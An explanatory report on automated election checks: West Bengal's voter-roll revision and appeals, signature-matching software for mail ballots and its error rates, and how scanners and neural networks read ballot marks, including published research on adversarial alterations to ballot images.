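In West Bengal, judges then took over the disputed cases, a process Indian officials call adjudication, which is unrelated to the review of unclear ballot marks. About 700 judicial officers from three states handled some 6 million cases. Supreme Court Observer's *West Bengal SIR* reports that they were handling 175,000 to 200,000 a day, or at least 250 each, which allows less than two minutes per case in an eight-hour day.

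The judges' rulings removed 2,716,393 people, according to the commission's count, cited by The Wire. Even if all of them were ineligible and had been on the mid-December list, they would make up only 21% of the 13.1 million voters flagged then. This suggests that about four in five flagged voters belonged on the roll, though the estimate is rough because officials may have removed some flagged voters before the judges took over.

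A removed voter could appeal to one of 19 tribunals, headed by former chief justices and senior judges of India's high courts. In March 2026, the Supreme Court ordered that the tribunals be set up, in a case that Mostari Banu, a homemaker from a village in Murshidabad district, had brought against the revision.

By August 7 the tribunals had decided 82,782 appeals. Of these, 75,443 (91%) ended with the voter on the roll and 7,339 with the voter off it, according to official figures in Chatterjee's *Only 2% of 38 lakh appeals against exclusion decided so far*. The voters who won had already missed the state election.

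The figures show that a large number of removals failed under closer review, but the 91% is not an error rate for the earlier removals. The tribunals had decided only about 2% of the appeals, possibly the easiest ones, and voters with good documents are more likely to appeal. The figures also combine appeals by removed voters with appeals by officials who wanted someone removed.

In August, news reports put the share of appeals that sought deletions at 81%. That figure rested on a claim by a petitioners' lawyer that removed voters had filed only about 700,000 of the 3.8 million appeals. The commission's reply to the court in September, which Roy reports in *SIR did not affect electoral results*, contradicts it:

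| Appeals in West Bengal | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Filed by excluded or deleted voters | 2,221,118 | 58% |
| Filed against a voter's inclusion | 1,610,311 | 42% |
| Decided so far | 126,194 | 3% |

Most appeals therefore came from people trying to get back on the roll. The tribunals had decided about 43,000 cases in the roughly six weeks since early August. At that pace, the remaining 3.7 million would take about ten years.

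A judicial officer had already ruled in favor of the voters named in the 1.6 million appeals against inclusion. The commission told the court in October that staff of the state's chief electoral officer had filed the appeals and that "these matters were not brought to the Commission," Roy reports in *West Bengal SIR appeals against voter inclusions filed by State CEO's office*. The commission relied on an April court order that let election authorities appeal. If the judges kept about 3.3 million of the 6 million people on the roll, the staff contested roughly half of those decisions. The voters could still vote in the state election, but they now face another case.

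### Which districts and communities the flags affected

Murshidabad accounted for 748,216 appeals and Malda for 531,617, together a third of the total. Both districts border Bangladesh and have Muslim majorities. The tribunals had decided just 595 of Murshidabad's appeals. The Collective also found that discrepancy notices were concentrated in these districts and in Kolkata Port, a constituency where nearly half the voters are Muslim.

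The same districts had started with low shares of unmapped voters, meaning that most people there could trace a link to a roll from 2002. This suggests they were not recent illegal migrants, but the second set of checks still flagged them.

No official count by religion exists, so journalists inferred the connection with Muslim voters from a geographic pattern. Murshidabad is also one of the state's most populous districts, which would raise its totals under any rule. However, abbreviations such as "Md" and "Sk" are common in Muslim names, so the spelling check could flag Muslims at a higher rate even if no one intended it. The commission could test this by comparing Muslim and Hindu voters within the same constituencies, as the researchers in Wisconsin compared racial groups within municipalities.

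### The commission's defense and the disputed seats

The commission calls claims of mass deletion exaggerated and politically driven. It told the Supreme Court that 99.77% of West Bengal's voters had received forms, according to Outlook India's *ECI Tells Supreme Court Claims Of Mass Voter Deletion In Bengal*. That figure is evidence of wide outreach, but it does not measure whether the flags were accurate.

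Its better argument is that judicial officers, who did not work for the commission, rejected 47% of the cases they heard, which makes it hard to dismiss the whole list as a software error. But a rejection may mean only that a voter failed to produce enough proof in a very short hearing, and the tribunals have so far reversed many such rulings.

The effect on the election is harder to establish. The revision removed about 9.08 million names in total, including entries that officials recorded as dead, moved, absent or duplicate. Derek O'Brien, a member of parliament for the Trinamool Congress, which opposed the revision, asked the Supreme Court to void the results in 31 of the state's seats. Petitioners say that in each of those seats, the number of voters who lost their registration exceeded the winning margin.

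The commission objects that O'Brien combined all the removals, including the dead, moved, absent and duplicate entries, which judges never considered. It says that in four seats it named, the party lost by more votes than the number of removals judges ordered. It also listed 21 seats that the party won even though these removals exceeded the margin. It argues that India's constitution allows challenges to a result only through election petitions, not because of faults in the roll.

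Comparing the number of removals with the winning margin cannot show who would have won. Suppose a candidate loses by 5,000 votes after officials remove 8,000 eligible voters. If 90% of those voters would have voted, the candidate would have needed about 85% of their votes to tie. That is possible if the removals fell on one party's supporters, but showing it requires evidence about who those voters were. The commission's list of 21 seats shows that the comparison is weak, but it does not prove that no result would have changed.

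### What the Supreme Court has decided

The court never stopped the revision in West Bengal, although Mamata Banerjee, then the state's chief minister, asked it to order that the election use the existing roll. The court has upheld the revision in Bihar, and the commission treats a May 27 ruling as approval of the West Bengal revision too.

In April, Justice Joymalya Bagchi observed that the commission had introduced the "logical discrepancy" category in West Bengal after saying in the Bihar case that voters with a link to the 2002 roll need not upload documents. On October 28, the commission's lawyer argued that the court had examined every step of the revision. Bagchi replied that the court had allowed the category in West Bengal only as an interim arrangement and had "not finally adjudicated upon the legality" of it, according to Roy's *We are yet to decide on validity of logical discrepancy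 in SIR*. At the same hearing, the court asked how someone already on the old roll could count as a discrepancy (Jain, *'Logical Discrepancy' Category Allowed In Bengal SIR As Interim Arrangement*, 2026).

The commission has continued to use the category in other states. Hindustan Times' *SIR* (2026) put the number of voters flagged for discrepancies at 17.6 million in September. The two December lists alone held 36.6 million names, so that count must cover different states or a later stage of the process. The newspaper also reported that two of the three election commissioners had objected to commission decisions at least 14 times.

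On November 23 the court told the commission to address the backlog by adding tribunals in consultation with the chief justice of the Calcutta High Court. It also told the tribunals to separate appeals by removed voters from appeals against people already on the roll, and to hear the removed voters first. The Pioneer's *SC directs ECI to increase strength of West Bengal SIR tribunals* reports that voters in places with upcoming municipal elections, starting with Kolkata, will get priority.

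## Comparing signatures on mail ballots

West Bengal's software flagged voters whose names were spelled differently in two records. For mail ballots, officials compare signatures, and a person's signature may change between the ages of 30 and 70 even if the spelling stays the same. In the 2018 midterm elections, U.S. officials rejected about 64,000 mail ballots because they decided that the signatures did not match, according to *Signature Verification* (2020).

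Most offices that verify signatures do it by eye. Companies that sell signature verification software say it is more reliable. Parascript's *SignatureXpert.AI*, a product page, points to poorly trained staff and to claims that people can manipulate the process for political ends. The company's *How ASV Supports VBM* (2020) adds that reviewers get tired. These are real weaknesses of human review, and a program applies the same test to every envelope. The quality of that test depends heavily on the signatures the office has on file.

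### From the envelope to a score

A high-speed scanner photographs the unopened envelope, and the program extracts the signature from the image, according to *Voter Signature Verification* by Scantastik, another vendor. The program uses a barcode to identify the voter and retrieve the reference signatures, which are the samples already on file. It crops the image to the signature box, removes printed lines and scales the signatures to the same size. If a voter writes past the edge of the box, the crop may cut off the end of her name, and the program then compares a partial signature with a complete one.

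Next, the program turns each image into numbers. In older systems, engineers chose what to measure, such as the slant, the ratio of height to width or the places where strokes cross. Newer systems use a neural network to produce an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on pairs of signatures until it gives similar lists for signatures by the same person and dissimilar lists for signatures by different people. Nobody decides what any single number stands for, so an official who wants to know why a signature failed may see only a score.

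The program then measures how far apart the two sets of numbers are and converts the distance into a similarity score. If the file holds several reference signatures, the program can average the scores or keep the best one. Envelopes that score above the threshold move on toward counting, and a person reviews any that score below it. Like any other flag, a low score does not prove that someone forged the signature.

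### How the threshold shifts work and errors

The false rejection rate is the share of genuine signatures that the software fails to match. The false acceptance rate is the share of signatures written by someone other than the voter that the software accepts. A stricter threshold raises false rejections and lowers false acceptances.

Suppose a hypothetical office receives 1,000,000 signed envelopes, and someone other than the voter signed 1,000 of them. That number is deliberately high, and it includes honest mistakes, such as a couple who sign each other's envelopes. The error rates in this table are also invented:

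| | Loose threshold | Middle | Strict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False rejection rate | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| False acceptance rate | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Genuine signatures sent to staff | 19,980 | 99,900 | 299,700 |
| Other people's signatures sent to staff | 700 | 900 | 980 |
| Other people's signatures accepted | 300 | 100 | 20 |
| Staff hours, at one minute per envelope | 345 | 1,680 | 5,011 |

Even at the loose threshold, 97% of the signatures that staff review are genuine. The strict threshold catches 280 more signatures that are not genuine, but takes about 4,700 more hours of work.

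A stricter threshold also causes more eligible voters to lose their ballots, because staff make mistakes too. Suppose staff wrongly reject 2% of the genuine signatures they review, and half of those voters cure the problem in time. About 200 eligible voters then lose their ballots at the loose threshold, 1,000 at the middle one and 3,000 at the strict one. Even if staff catch every wrong signature they see, the strict threshold loses ten genuine ballots for each additional wrong signature it stops. An office that considered losing a genuine ballot and accepting a wrong signature equally bad would choose the loose threshold.

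### Why the signatures on file matter

Nobody signs the same way twice. Take one measurement, such as slant, and suppose it varies around a voter's own average with a standard deviation of σ, a measure of the typical variation. If the program compares the envelope with the average of *n* reference signatures, the difference between them has a standard deviation of:

σ × √(1 + 1 ÷ *n*)

Suppose a voter's genuine signatures vary around their average in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the program compares each new signature with the average of the references on file. With one reference, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.41σ, because the reference also varies from the voter's average. With five, it is 1.10σ. If the program flags any difference larger than 2σ, it will flag about 16% of the voter's genuine signatures with one reference and about 7% with five.

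Some people's writing varies more than others'. If the same limit applied to a voter whose slant varied twice as much, about 48% of her genuine signatures would fail against a single reference. A program can't distinguish an inconsistent signer from an impostor with only one reference, but it could use several to estimate how much a voter's signature varies and allow for it.

The calculation also assumes that the voter made every signature recently and with the same kind of pen. Brinson Bell (2024) told county election boards in *Numbered Memo 2024-04* that most registration signatures in North Carolina come from the motor vehicle agency, where people sign with a stylus on an electronic pad. These images typically have low resolution and may lack part of the signature. Voters who request a ballot online sign with a mouse or a finger. The program may therefore compare an ink signature with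 one drawn by finger on a screen, and several old or poor reference signatures can all be wrong in the same way.

Young voters have had less time to settle on a signature, and the election office may have only the one from their first driver's license. Illness, disability or age can make a voter's hand shake. Newly naturalized citizens may have learned to write in another alphabet, and the office has had little time to collect samples from them. People with two surnames sometimes sign with only one.

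Human reviewers can consider why a voter's signatures might differ. North Carolina's guidance tells them to consider trembling, a missing second surname and a signature style that has changed over time. The California Secretary of State's rules, *Petition Processing, Signature Verification, Ballot Processing, and Ballot Counting*, also let them consider the voter's primary language and the age of the signatures on file. A program that compares only two images has none of this information.

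### Laboratory tests and real envelopes

Signature software can look more dependable in laboratory tests than it would be in an election. CEDAR, a standard test collection from the University at Buffalo, contains 24 genuine signatures and 24 forgeries for each of 55 people. Researchers can therefore give a program several clean reference signatures from the same person, all in ink on paper, while an election office may have only one, made years earlier on a different surface.

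Half of the signatures in such a collection are forgeries, a far higher share than in an election. If a program rejects 5% of genuine signatures and accepts 5% of forgeries, 95% of the signatures it flags in the test set are forgeries, compared with fewer than 2% of those it would flag among the million hypothetical envelopes.

Laboratory forgeries may be harder to catch than real ones, since test forgers often practice copying a signature, while a relative who signs for a voter may not try to imitate the voter's signature. A program could therefore accept a smaller share of forgeries in an election than in the laboratory. An election office can learn its own error rates only by testing the software on its own envelopes and reference signatures.

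### North Carolina's pilot

A 2023 North Carolina law required a test of this kind. The North Carolina State Board of Elections' *State Board Finalizes Presidential Primary Candidates* (2024) names the ten counties that took part, including Durham, Rowan and Bertie, and describes the pilot as experimental. The pilot covered mail ballots from the 2024 primary, and its results could not affect whether any ballot counted.

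The state board set one match sensitivity for all ten counties. According to Brinson Bell, the board's executive director at the time, the process began with the signature in the voter's electronic file, generally the most recent one. If the software found a match, nobody reviewed the envelope further. If it didn't, the county's election board compared the signatures in an open meeting. Before rejecting a signature, the county board had to compare it with every other one on file and find beyond a reasonable doubt that it differed from all of them in "multiple, significant, and obvious respects."

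According to Carolina Public Press, Brinson Bell reported to the legislature that the software failed to match 239 of 2,235 signatures, or about 11%. People then approved all but six of those, so at most 2.5% of the software's flags were right. Even the six may have been genuine, since failing two comparisons does not establish who signed.

In Rowan County, the software flagged 24 of 308 envelopes, and staff thought all but one matched. The flagged voters were 67 years old on average. Sharon Main, the county's elections director, said the similarities were still visible in signatures that had become "shakier or more sideways." This suggests that the software had trouble with aging handwriting, but people who vote by mail in a primary may be older in general. Comparing the ages of the 24 voters with those of the other 284 would show whether age made a difference.

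Some failures were unrelated to how the voter signed. The scanners had trouble reading barcodes. Writing outside the small signature boxes caused software errors, as did comparing ink signatures with digital ones from the motor vehicle agency. The state had also struggled to find a vendor, and the equipment did not arrive until June 2024, three months after the primary, so the counties were checking envelopes from that election without a counting deadline.

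The pilot cost more than $450,000, or about $200 per envelope, although most of the money went to equipment that counties could reuse. Durham County spent 80 staff hours on it, while Bertie County, which had only one envelope to review, needed an hour or two. Bertie's director was glad to get a head start on a possible statewide program, but Halifax County's director wanted much more testing. Jay DeLancy, an activist who had urged lawmakers to fund signature verification in 2018, changed his mind after reading the results and said it was "just not going to work" for elections.

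The results provide little evidence about security, because nobody rechecked the 1,996 signatures that the software accepted. The results would have looked the same whether the false acceptance rate was zero or 50%. The counties could have measured that rate by adding sample signatures that they knew were not written by the voter.

### Whose ballots people reject

Washington State votes by mail, and trained workers must examine the signature on every ballot declaration, so its record is mainly evidence about human judgment. In the 2020 general election, officials rejected about 30,000 of some 4.2 million ballots, or 0.72%, according to The JOLT News' *Less than one percent of ballots rejected in Thurston County in 2020*. InvestigateWest's *Why does Washington state reject tens of thousands of ballots?* reports that almost 24,000 of those were rejected because of signature mismatches.

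The Washington State Auditor's *Evaluating Washington's Ballot Rejection Rates* (2022) found that county was the factor most strongly related to ballot rejection. Rejection rates ranged from 0.04% in Columbia County to 1.50% in Franklin County. Auditors reviewed more than 7,200 signatures and found that counties with low rejection rates seemed more willing to accept inconclusive signatures. In effect, each county applied its own unwritten threshold. A statewide software setting, such as the one in North Carolina's pilot, would remove some of that variation.

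Age mattered too. *Understanding Trends in Challenged and Rejected Mailed Ballots* presents rejection rates for Washington's primary and general elections from 2020 to 2024, for all reasons combined:

| Voter's age | Ballots rejected |
|---|---:|
| 18 to 25 | 3.6% |
| 26 to 45 | 1.6% |
| 46 to 65 | 0.9% |
| 66 or over | 0.5% |

In the general elections covered by the same data, officials rejected 0.96% of Hispanic voters' ballots for signature mismatches, 0.94% of Asian voters' and 0.79% of Black voters', compared with 0.50% of white voters'. The Week's *Washington state audit reveals Black voters' mail ballots were tossed* reports that the auditor found a larger gap in 2020, with a signature-related rejection rate of one in 40 for Black voters, four times the rate for white voters. The two sources cover different elections, and both estimated race statistically, which may account for some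 of the difference.

The auditors found no evidence of bias in these decisions. The Hill's *Ballots from people of color, men and young voters rejected* mentions two other possible explanations from the audit: frequent signature changes among young voters and language barriers. The auditors agreed with 98% of the rejections they reviewed, according to The Spokesman-Review.

That agreement shows that the auditors and the counties applied similar standards, but not that the rejected signatures were false. The auditors had taken the same training as the election workers and were also judging images. If a voter's signature had changed completely since she registered, both groups would wrongly reject it. To find the true error rate, someone would have to ask a random sample of the rejected voters whether they had signed.

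Alex Street, a political scientist at Carroll College in Montana, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that officials were probably "wrongfully rejecting quite a lot of signatures for every one they do correctly flag." *FBI Has Looked at Using Questionable AI Tech to Review Signatures* (Kohler and Clark, 2026) cites an estimate for Ohio of 32 wrongful rejections for every correct one. If that is right, about 97% of the rejected signatures were genuine.

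The two states' results also suggest that people and software may wrongly reject different voters' signatures. Washington's officials rejected the youngest voters' ballots most often and the oldest voters' least often, while the software in Rowan County flagged voters whose average age was 67. Rowan's 24 envelopes are too few to establish a pattern, and Washington's age figures include late and unsigned ballots. But an office cannot assume that software will repeat or correct its staff's errors, and would have to measure the software's false rejections separately for each age group.

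Signature mismatches remained common in Washington, with more than 24,000 in the 2024 general election, according to Beihl's *Washington State 2022 Audit of Rejected Mail Ballots Offers Valuable Insights*. The Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report SSB 6269* (2024) summarizes a pilot project the state created that year to try other ways of verifying voters.

### What state law requires after a failed match

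California lets software accept a signature but not reject one. Under *§ 3019* as amended in 2025 (Counsel Stack), officials must presume that the signature is the voter's, and similar characteristics are enough for a match. If the software finds no match, two officials review the signature and can reject it only if each finds beyond a reasonable doubt that it differs in multiple, significant and obvious respects from every signature in the voter's registration record. They may not consider the voter's party, race or ethnicity.

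In Colorado, if a device cannot match a signature with the one in the state registration system, election judges must compare the two, according to LegalFix's *Section 1-7.5-107.3*. The copy of the law published by Counsel Stack assigns this comparison to two judges of different political parties.

These rules help protect voters from false rejections. In North Carolina, 239 voters would have failed instead of six if the software had made the final decision. The protection is weaker if reviewers tend to agree with the software, which is known as automation bias. The rules also don't prevent false acceptances, because a person may never see a signature that the software accepts. Offices can find those errors only if staff also check a sample of the accepted envelopes.

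In California, a voter whose signature still fails can correct the problem. The office must normally mail a notice by the next business day, with a postage-paid return envelope, and also call, text or email if it has the voter's contact details. The voter signs a statement under penalty of perjury and can return it by mail, email or fax, in person or at a drop box. For a regular statewide election, the statement must arrive within 22 days after Election Day. Other states allow less time. For example, Georgia gave voters three days after the election in 2020.

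Officials compare the signature on the cure statement with the same file that caused the problem, so a voter whose handwriting has changed since she registered may fail again, even though she answered the letter and swore that the ballot was hers. If officials accept the new signature, they must add it to her record, even when the statement arrives too late for the ballot to count. The software then has a recent signature for comparison the next time she votes.

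The national figures do not show how often voters cure a mismatch, because the roughly 700,000 mail ballots that went through a cure process in 2024 include ballots with other defects, such as a missing signature. To judge its own process, an office would need to record how many signatures the software flagged, how many of those the staff rejected, how many voters replied and how many of them cured the mismatch. A low final rejection rate could mean that the software made few errors, or that it made many and thousands of voters had to correct them.

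### The FBI and Fulton County's envelopes

In January 2026 the FBI raided the election office of Fulton County, Georgia, and took about 700 boxes of records from the 2020 election, including about 150,000 mail ballots. President Trump lost the state that year by 11,779 votes and has repeatedly claimed, without evidence, that the election was stolen. Kohler and Clark report that the FBI explored using AI to judge the signatures on tens of thousands of the seized envelopes. They cite internal communications and an agency technology specialist familiar with the work. This evidence establishes that the FBI considered the method, but it does not show that the FBI ran the software on the envelopes.

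The Associated Press' *The FBI is directing hundreds of analysts to its probe* (2026) reported in early July that the FBI had already asked field offices for more than 200 staff for the investigation. Kohler and Clark saw a memo giving the number as 260 analysts.

The internal communications suggest that the FBI planned to compare the signature on each envelope with only one other, such as the one on a registration form. Experts told Kohler and Clark that this makes discrepancies significantly more likely, and banks, which also verify signatures, compare more of them. Whoever builds the tool also sets the threshold for flagging a mismatch, and can lengthen or shorten the list of suspect envelopes by changing it.

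North Carolina's results indicate the possible scale. If software failed to match 11% of 150,000 genuine signatures, it would flag about 16,000 envelopes, more than Trump's losing margin, even if there were no fraud. A false rejection rate of 8% would be enough to exceed that margin. The FBI's software might do better or worse, and the bureau might examine fewer envelopes. But a count of failed matches would mean little unless the FBI first measured how often the same method failed on signatures known to be genuine.

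Some of the bureau's staff had similar doubts. One source told Kohler and Clark that employees were stressing the limits of signature analysis to reduce political pressure to find fraud, and arguing that nobody had done it at this scale. A source also said colleagues expected the effort to continue "whether they find anything or not."

Checking signatures six years after an election also lacks the safeguards that protect voters during one. In California, voters whose signatures fail the check get a letter and can still have their ballots counted if they fix the problem. It is too late for a Fulton County voter from 2020 to do this, and the voter may have since moved, died or developed a different signature. Officials also separate ballots from their envelopes before counting them, so no one could tell from a suspicious signature which candidate received the vote.

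A second agency, Georgia's State Election Board, may soon be able to run its own signature comparison. On November 24, 2026, a judge ordered Fulton County to give the board a digital copy of the ballots and other records that the FBI had seized, according to PBS News' *Georgia's Fulton County ordered to give copy of 2020 election records* (2026). The board had been trying to get some of the county's 2020 records for more than two years. If the copy includes images of the envelopes, the board would also have to decide which reference signatures to use and where to set the threshold.

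## Reading marks on paper ballots

Once workers separate a mail ballot from its envelope, nobody can ask the voter what a mark on it meant. The vote then depends on how a scanner reads the mark and whether the software passes unclear marks to a person.

Scanners in use typically apply a fixed rule, not machine learning. The software measures how dark each voting target is and compares the result with a preset number, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Ballot Scanners Using Supervised Learning* (Barretto, Chown and colleagues, 2021). Documents from two manufacturers, VotingWorks and Dominion, describe versions of this rule. According to Verified Voting's *Liberty Vote (Dominion) ImageCast Central*, Dominion's equipment was used in parts of 28 states in 2021 and is now called Liberty Vote. Researchers have trained models that read unusual marks better, but they tested them on stored images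 and printed samples, not in live elections.

### From paper to votes

VotingWorks' *Ballot Interpretation* describes how its software reads a hand-marked ballot:

1. The scanner takes an image of each side, and the software converts it to pure black and white. It sets the cutoff separately for each image so that tinted paper does not look like ink.
2. The software checks for unbroken vertical black lines, which usually mean dirt in the scanner, and stops if it finds one.
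3. It finds the timing marks, small black rectangles around the edges that form a grid. If they are too close together, someone printed the ballot at the wrong size, and the software rejects it.
4. It reads a QR code that identifies the precinct and ballot layout but contains no votes. The layout gives the position of every bubble.
5. It compares each bubble with a picture of an empty one and calculates how much of the area the voter filled. An empty bubble usually scores below 1%.
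6. It counts a vote if the score passes the threshold, which is 7% by default.

At that setting, an X or a half-filled bubble counts, but a light dot or a fold through the bubble does not. VotingWorks' *Reliably Detectable Marks* says that by default the system treats every mark as either valid or invalid. An election office can add a lower threshold so that people review the marks that fall just short of counting.

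Dominion Voting's *Dual Threshold Technology (Marginal Marks)* describes a rule with two thresholds. A mark above the upper one counts as a vote, and a mark below the lower one does not. Barretto and colleagues give the defaults as 35% and 12%. If a mark falls between them, a polling-place scanner can return the ballot so the voter can fix it. Mail voters are not present to fix their ballots, so an office can send the ballot image to adjudication instead.

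A mark that fills 10% of a bubble would therefore count under VotingWorks' default but not under Dominion's, and nobody would review it in either case. The comparison is rough because the two companies may measure darkness differently.

### Marks that darkness cannot settle

Barretto and colleagues labeled 149,394 voting targets by hand on ballots from a 2009 election in Humboldt County, California. About 8.5% of the marks did not follow the instructions. These included 1,903 light marks, 1,115 X's, 489 partly filled targets, 93 check marks and 316 targets that voters had filled in and then crossed out.

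A voter who crosses out a filled bubble adds ink to it, so a rule that judges marks by darkness will usually count a vote for the candidate the voter rejected. Raising the threshold enough to exclude these marks would also exclude ordinary votes. The researchers searched for thresholds that would make the rule more accurate than their trained model, and the best pair of thresholds sent 97% of contests to human review.

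### What trained classifiers gain

The model was a small neural network trained on the labeled images to sort marks into types such as blank, properly filled, X-marked and crossed out, and it gave a probability for each. A contest went to human review if the model's confidence about the contest as a whole was below 95%, or if it found three or more types of mark there.

The researchers compared the network with their own imitation of Dominion's rule on 68,612 targets it had not trained on:

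| Method | Targets misread | Targets sent to review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Darkness rule | 72 | 2,181 (3.2%) |
| Neural network | 24 | 1,465 (2.1%) |
| Both, with disagreements sent to review | 15 | 3,242 (4.7%) |

The network made a third as many mistakes and needed less human work. These figures assume that reviewers decide every contest correctly, and a real Dominion scanner might do better or worse than the imitation. The gain also depends on how many unusual marks the ballots have. On ballots from Pueblo County, Colorado, which had very few, the darkness rule made almost no mistakes, so the network had little to improve.

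Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) give accuracy by type of mark in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*. They used a newer collection from the University of Connecticut, with computer-generated versions of the marks voters make. A pen rest is a small accidental mark that should not count. Three of their models scored as follows:

| Type of mark | Linear classifier | ResNet-20 | CaiT |
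|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blank bubble | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Filled bubble | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pen rest | 98.2% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Check mark | 94.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Cross | 75.7% | 96.0% | 94.5% |

The linear classifier multiplies each pixel's value by a fixed weight and adds the results. ResNet-20 is a convolutional network, which detects small shapes such as edges and crossing lines. CaiT is a vision transformer, a larger design that relates different parts of an image. Both networks handle crosses far better than the linear classifier, but they still misread about one in 20.

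A fixed rule with a low threshold can also count most X's, as VotingWorks' rule does. The stronger reason to use a trained model is to read marks that a voter has filled in and then crossed out, but the Connecticut collection does not include any.

Training data matters more than the choice of network. When Kamal and colleagues trained the same models only on blank and filled bubbles, none scored above 93% on the full collection, although all were perfect on the clear marks. A manufacturer that reported accuracy only on properly filled ballots would miss this weakness.

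### Ballots that look blank but scan as votes

A trained image classifier can make mistakes that no person would. Someone who knows how it works can change its result by altering an image too slightly for people to notice. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested this on ballots in *Busting the Paper Ballot*. They assumed that an attacker had compromised a ballot printing company and altered empty bubbles so that software would read them as votes.

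The researchers assembled 42,679 blank and filled bubbles, then added 423,703 artificial patterns close to the border between a vote and a non-vote, which they labeled using an optical scanner. They trained six models on the combined set. On clear bubbles, five of the models were at least 99.9% accurate, and the linear classifier was 91.7% accurate. With the borderline patterns included, accuracy fell to between 91% and 94% for the five models and to 60% for the linear classifier.

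They then tested 500 blank bubbles per model, before and after printing and scanning them. The alterations in this table are at a strength that the researchers judged invisible on paper:

| Model | Adjustable numbers in the model | Unaltered blanks read as votes, printed | Altered blanks read as votes, on screen | Altered blanks read as votes, printed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear classifier | 2,001 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
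| Small convolutional network | 28,818 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | 568,033 | 0.6% | 100% | 4% |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 14.7 million | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Twins (vision transformer) | 56 million | 0% | 100% | 16% |
| CaiT (vision transformer) | 57 million | 0% | 100% | 86% |

Printing and scanning removed much of the effect, because an office laser printer imitates gray with patterns of black dots. The same noise also caused several models to fall below 90% accuracy on unaltered printed bubbles until the researchers added a filter to clean up the images.

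In their 2026 study, Kamal and colleagues showed that a model can withstand one kind of alteration and fail against another. They tested four models against six kinds of alteration and printed 144,000 images. Half of the images showed blank bubbles and half showed filled ones, so an accuracy near 50% can mean that a model read almost every blank bubble as a vote.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered printed images | Accuracy under the most damaging alteration |
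|---|---:|---:|
| CaiT | 99.4% | 50.1% |
| Linear classifier | 97.7% | 55.2% |
| VGG-16 | 97.2% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 97.6% | 97.1% |

VGG-16 had made no mistakes on the comparable printed bubbles in 2025. ResNet-20 misread every image on screen under three of the six alterations, but almost none of the same images after printing. A manufacturer therefore can't show that a model is safe by testing it on screen, making it larger or trying only one kind of alteration.

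The CaiT result may overstate the danger. For each model, six election security experts chose the strongest alterations they considered invisible, and the researchers used the most common choice across all four models. In CaiT's worst case, that choice was five times as strong as any expert had chosen for CaiT, so some voters might have noticed the alteration. But another kind of alteration, at a strength that four of the six experts would have accepted, reduced CaiT's accuracy to 50.3%.

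Both studies assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model. This is reasonable because federal voting system guidelines require manufacturers to disclose how their equipment classifies marks. The attacker would also need control of a ballot printer, which is much harder to get. As far as Mahmood and colleagues know, no real tabulator uses any of their models, so their results are a warning about future equipment, not evidence of a flaw in today's scanners.

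Neither study tested a darkness rule, which would probably read these bubbles as blank because a faint alteration adds little ink. To reduce ordinary errors, Barretto and colleagues used both methods and sent disagreements to a person. The same approach might therefore also catch altered ballots, but it would need testing on printed ballots before anyone relied on it.

Mahmood and colleagues recommend that manufacturers disclose how their machines interpret marks and that states set clearer standards for voter intent, so that researchers can label borderline marks consistently. They also call for models that classify marks more as people do, and for scanners that privately warn a voter about a mark the software might misread.

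### How many misread marks could change a result

Suppose 100,000 people vote and 12% skip a state legislative contest, about the rate in Nevada in 2020. The leader has 45,000 votes and the opponent 43,000.

Ordinary scanning errors are unlikely to change this result. At the darkness rule's error rate in the Humboldt test, the software would misread about 210 of the 200,000 bubbles. If each error were equally likely to help either candidate, the errors would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the margin by about 15 votes. Even if all 210 helped the opponent, the leader would still win comfortably. The risk is greater in a contest decided by a few dozen votes, particularly if one candidate's supporters make unusual marks more often.

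An error that always favors one candidate is more dangerous. Suppose the software reads the opponent's empty bubble as a vote on a certain share of ballots:

- On the 12,000 ballots with no choice in the contest, each error gives the opponent a vote.
- On the leader's 45,000 ballots, each error creates an overvote, meaning too many choices, and the leader loses the vote if nobody corrects it.
- On the opponent's 43,000 ballots, an error changes nothing.

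The error rate that would erase the lead is:

2,000 ÷ (12,000 + 45,000) ≈ 3.5%

Kamal and colleagues derive the same relationship in general form. The error rate needed to erase the lead rises if voters can correct overvotes. Mahmood and colleagues give an example in which 70% of affected voters ask for a new ballot and 30% submit the old one anyway. Under that assumption, the rate would be about 7.8%. If the lead were 500 votes, the rates would be about 0.9% without correction and 2% with it.

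If every ballot carried the alteration, Twins' 16% error rate in the 2025 test would be enough to change the result of the 2,000-vote contest under either assumption. ResNet-20's 4% error rate would be enough only if almost nobody corrected an overvote.

Polling-place warnings could expose the problem. At an error rate of 7.8%, about 3,500 of the leader's supporters would get a warning that they had chosen two candidates when they had marked only one. Officials who tracked overvotes by contest would see a sudden increase in one race. Mail ballots may not get this check. The Iowa Administrative Code (2025) requires offices that use Dominion's central scanner to program it to accept overvoted ballots. The scanner flags blank ballots, unreadable ones and those with write-in votes.

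An office could catch the error before the election by scanning unmarked ballots from the printer's delivery. At an error rate of 3.5%, a test of 100 randomly chosen blank ballots would produce at least one false vote about 97% of the time. With 200 ballots, the chance of missing the problem would be below 0.1%. The office would have to use ballots from the actual print run, because a clean test deck from another printer would not reveal the error.

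Adjudication is less likely to catch the error when a model reads an empty bubble as a vote with high confidence, because the model would probably not flag the ballot. A hand check of the paper after the election could catch it, because a person would see that the bubble was empty.

### What reviewers see on the screen

Dominion Voting's *Democracy Suite ImageCast Adjudication User Guide* (2022) describes how people review the marks that software flags. An administrator first chooses whether to send reviewers all ballots or only certain kinds, such as those with marginal marks, overvotes, write-ins or blank contests. If the administrator leaves out marginal marks, a ballot whose only problem is a faint mark may never reach a reviewer.

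The reviewer sees the scanned ballot with colored labels on top. Green shows a mark the software counted, and yellow shows a marginal mark it did not count. The reviewer can click a target to add or remove a vote, open a record of how the scanner originally read the ballot, or set a difficult ballot aside with a note for an administrator.

Reviewers can hide the colored labels to see the mark on its own, but they must turn them back on to change a vote. They therefore always correct votes with the software's reading in view. A yellow mark stays uncounted unless someone clicks on it, so a hurried reviewer who does nothing accepts the software's decision.

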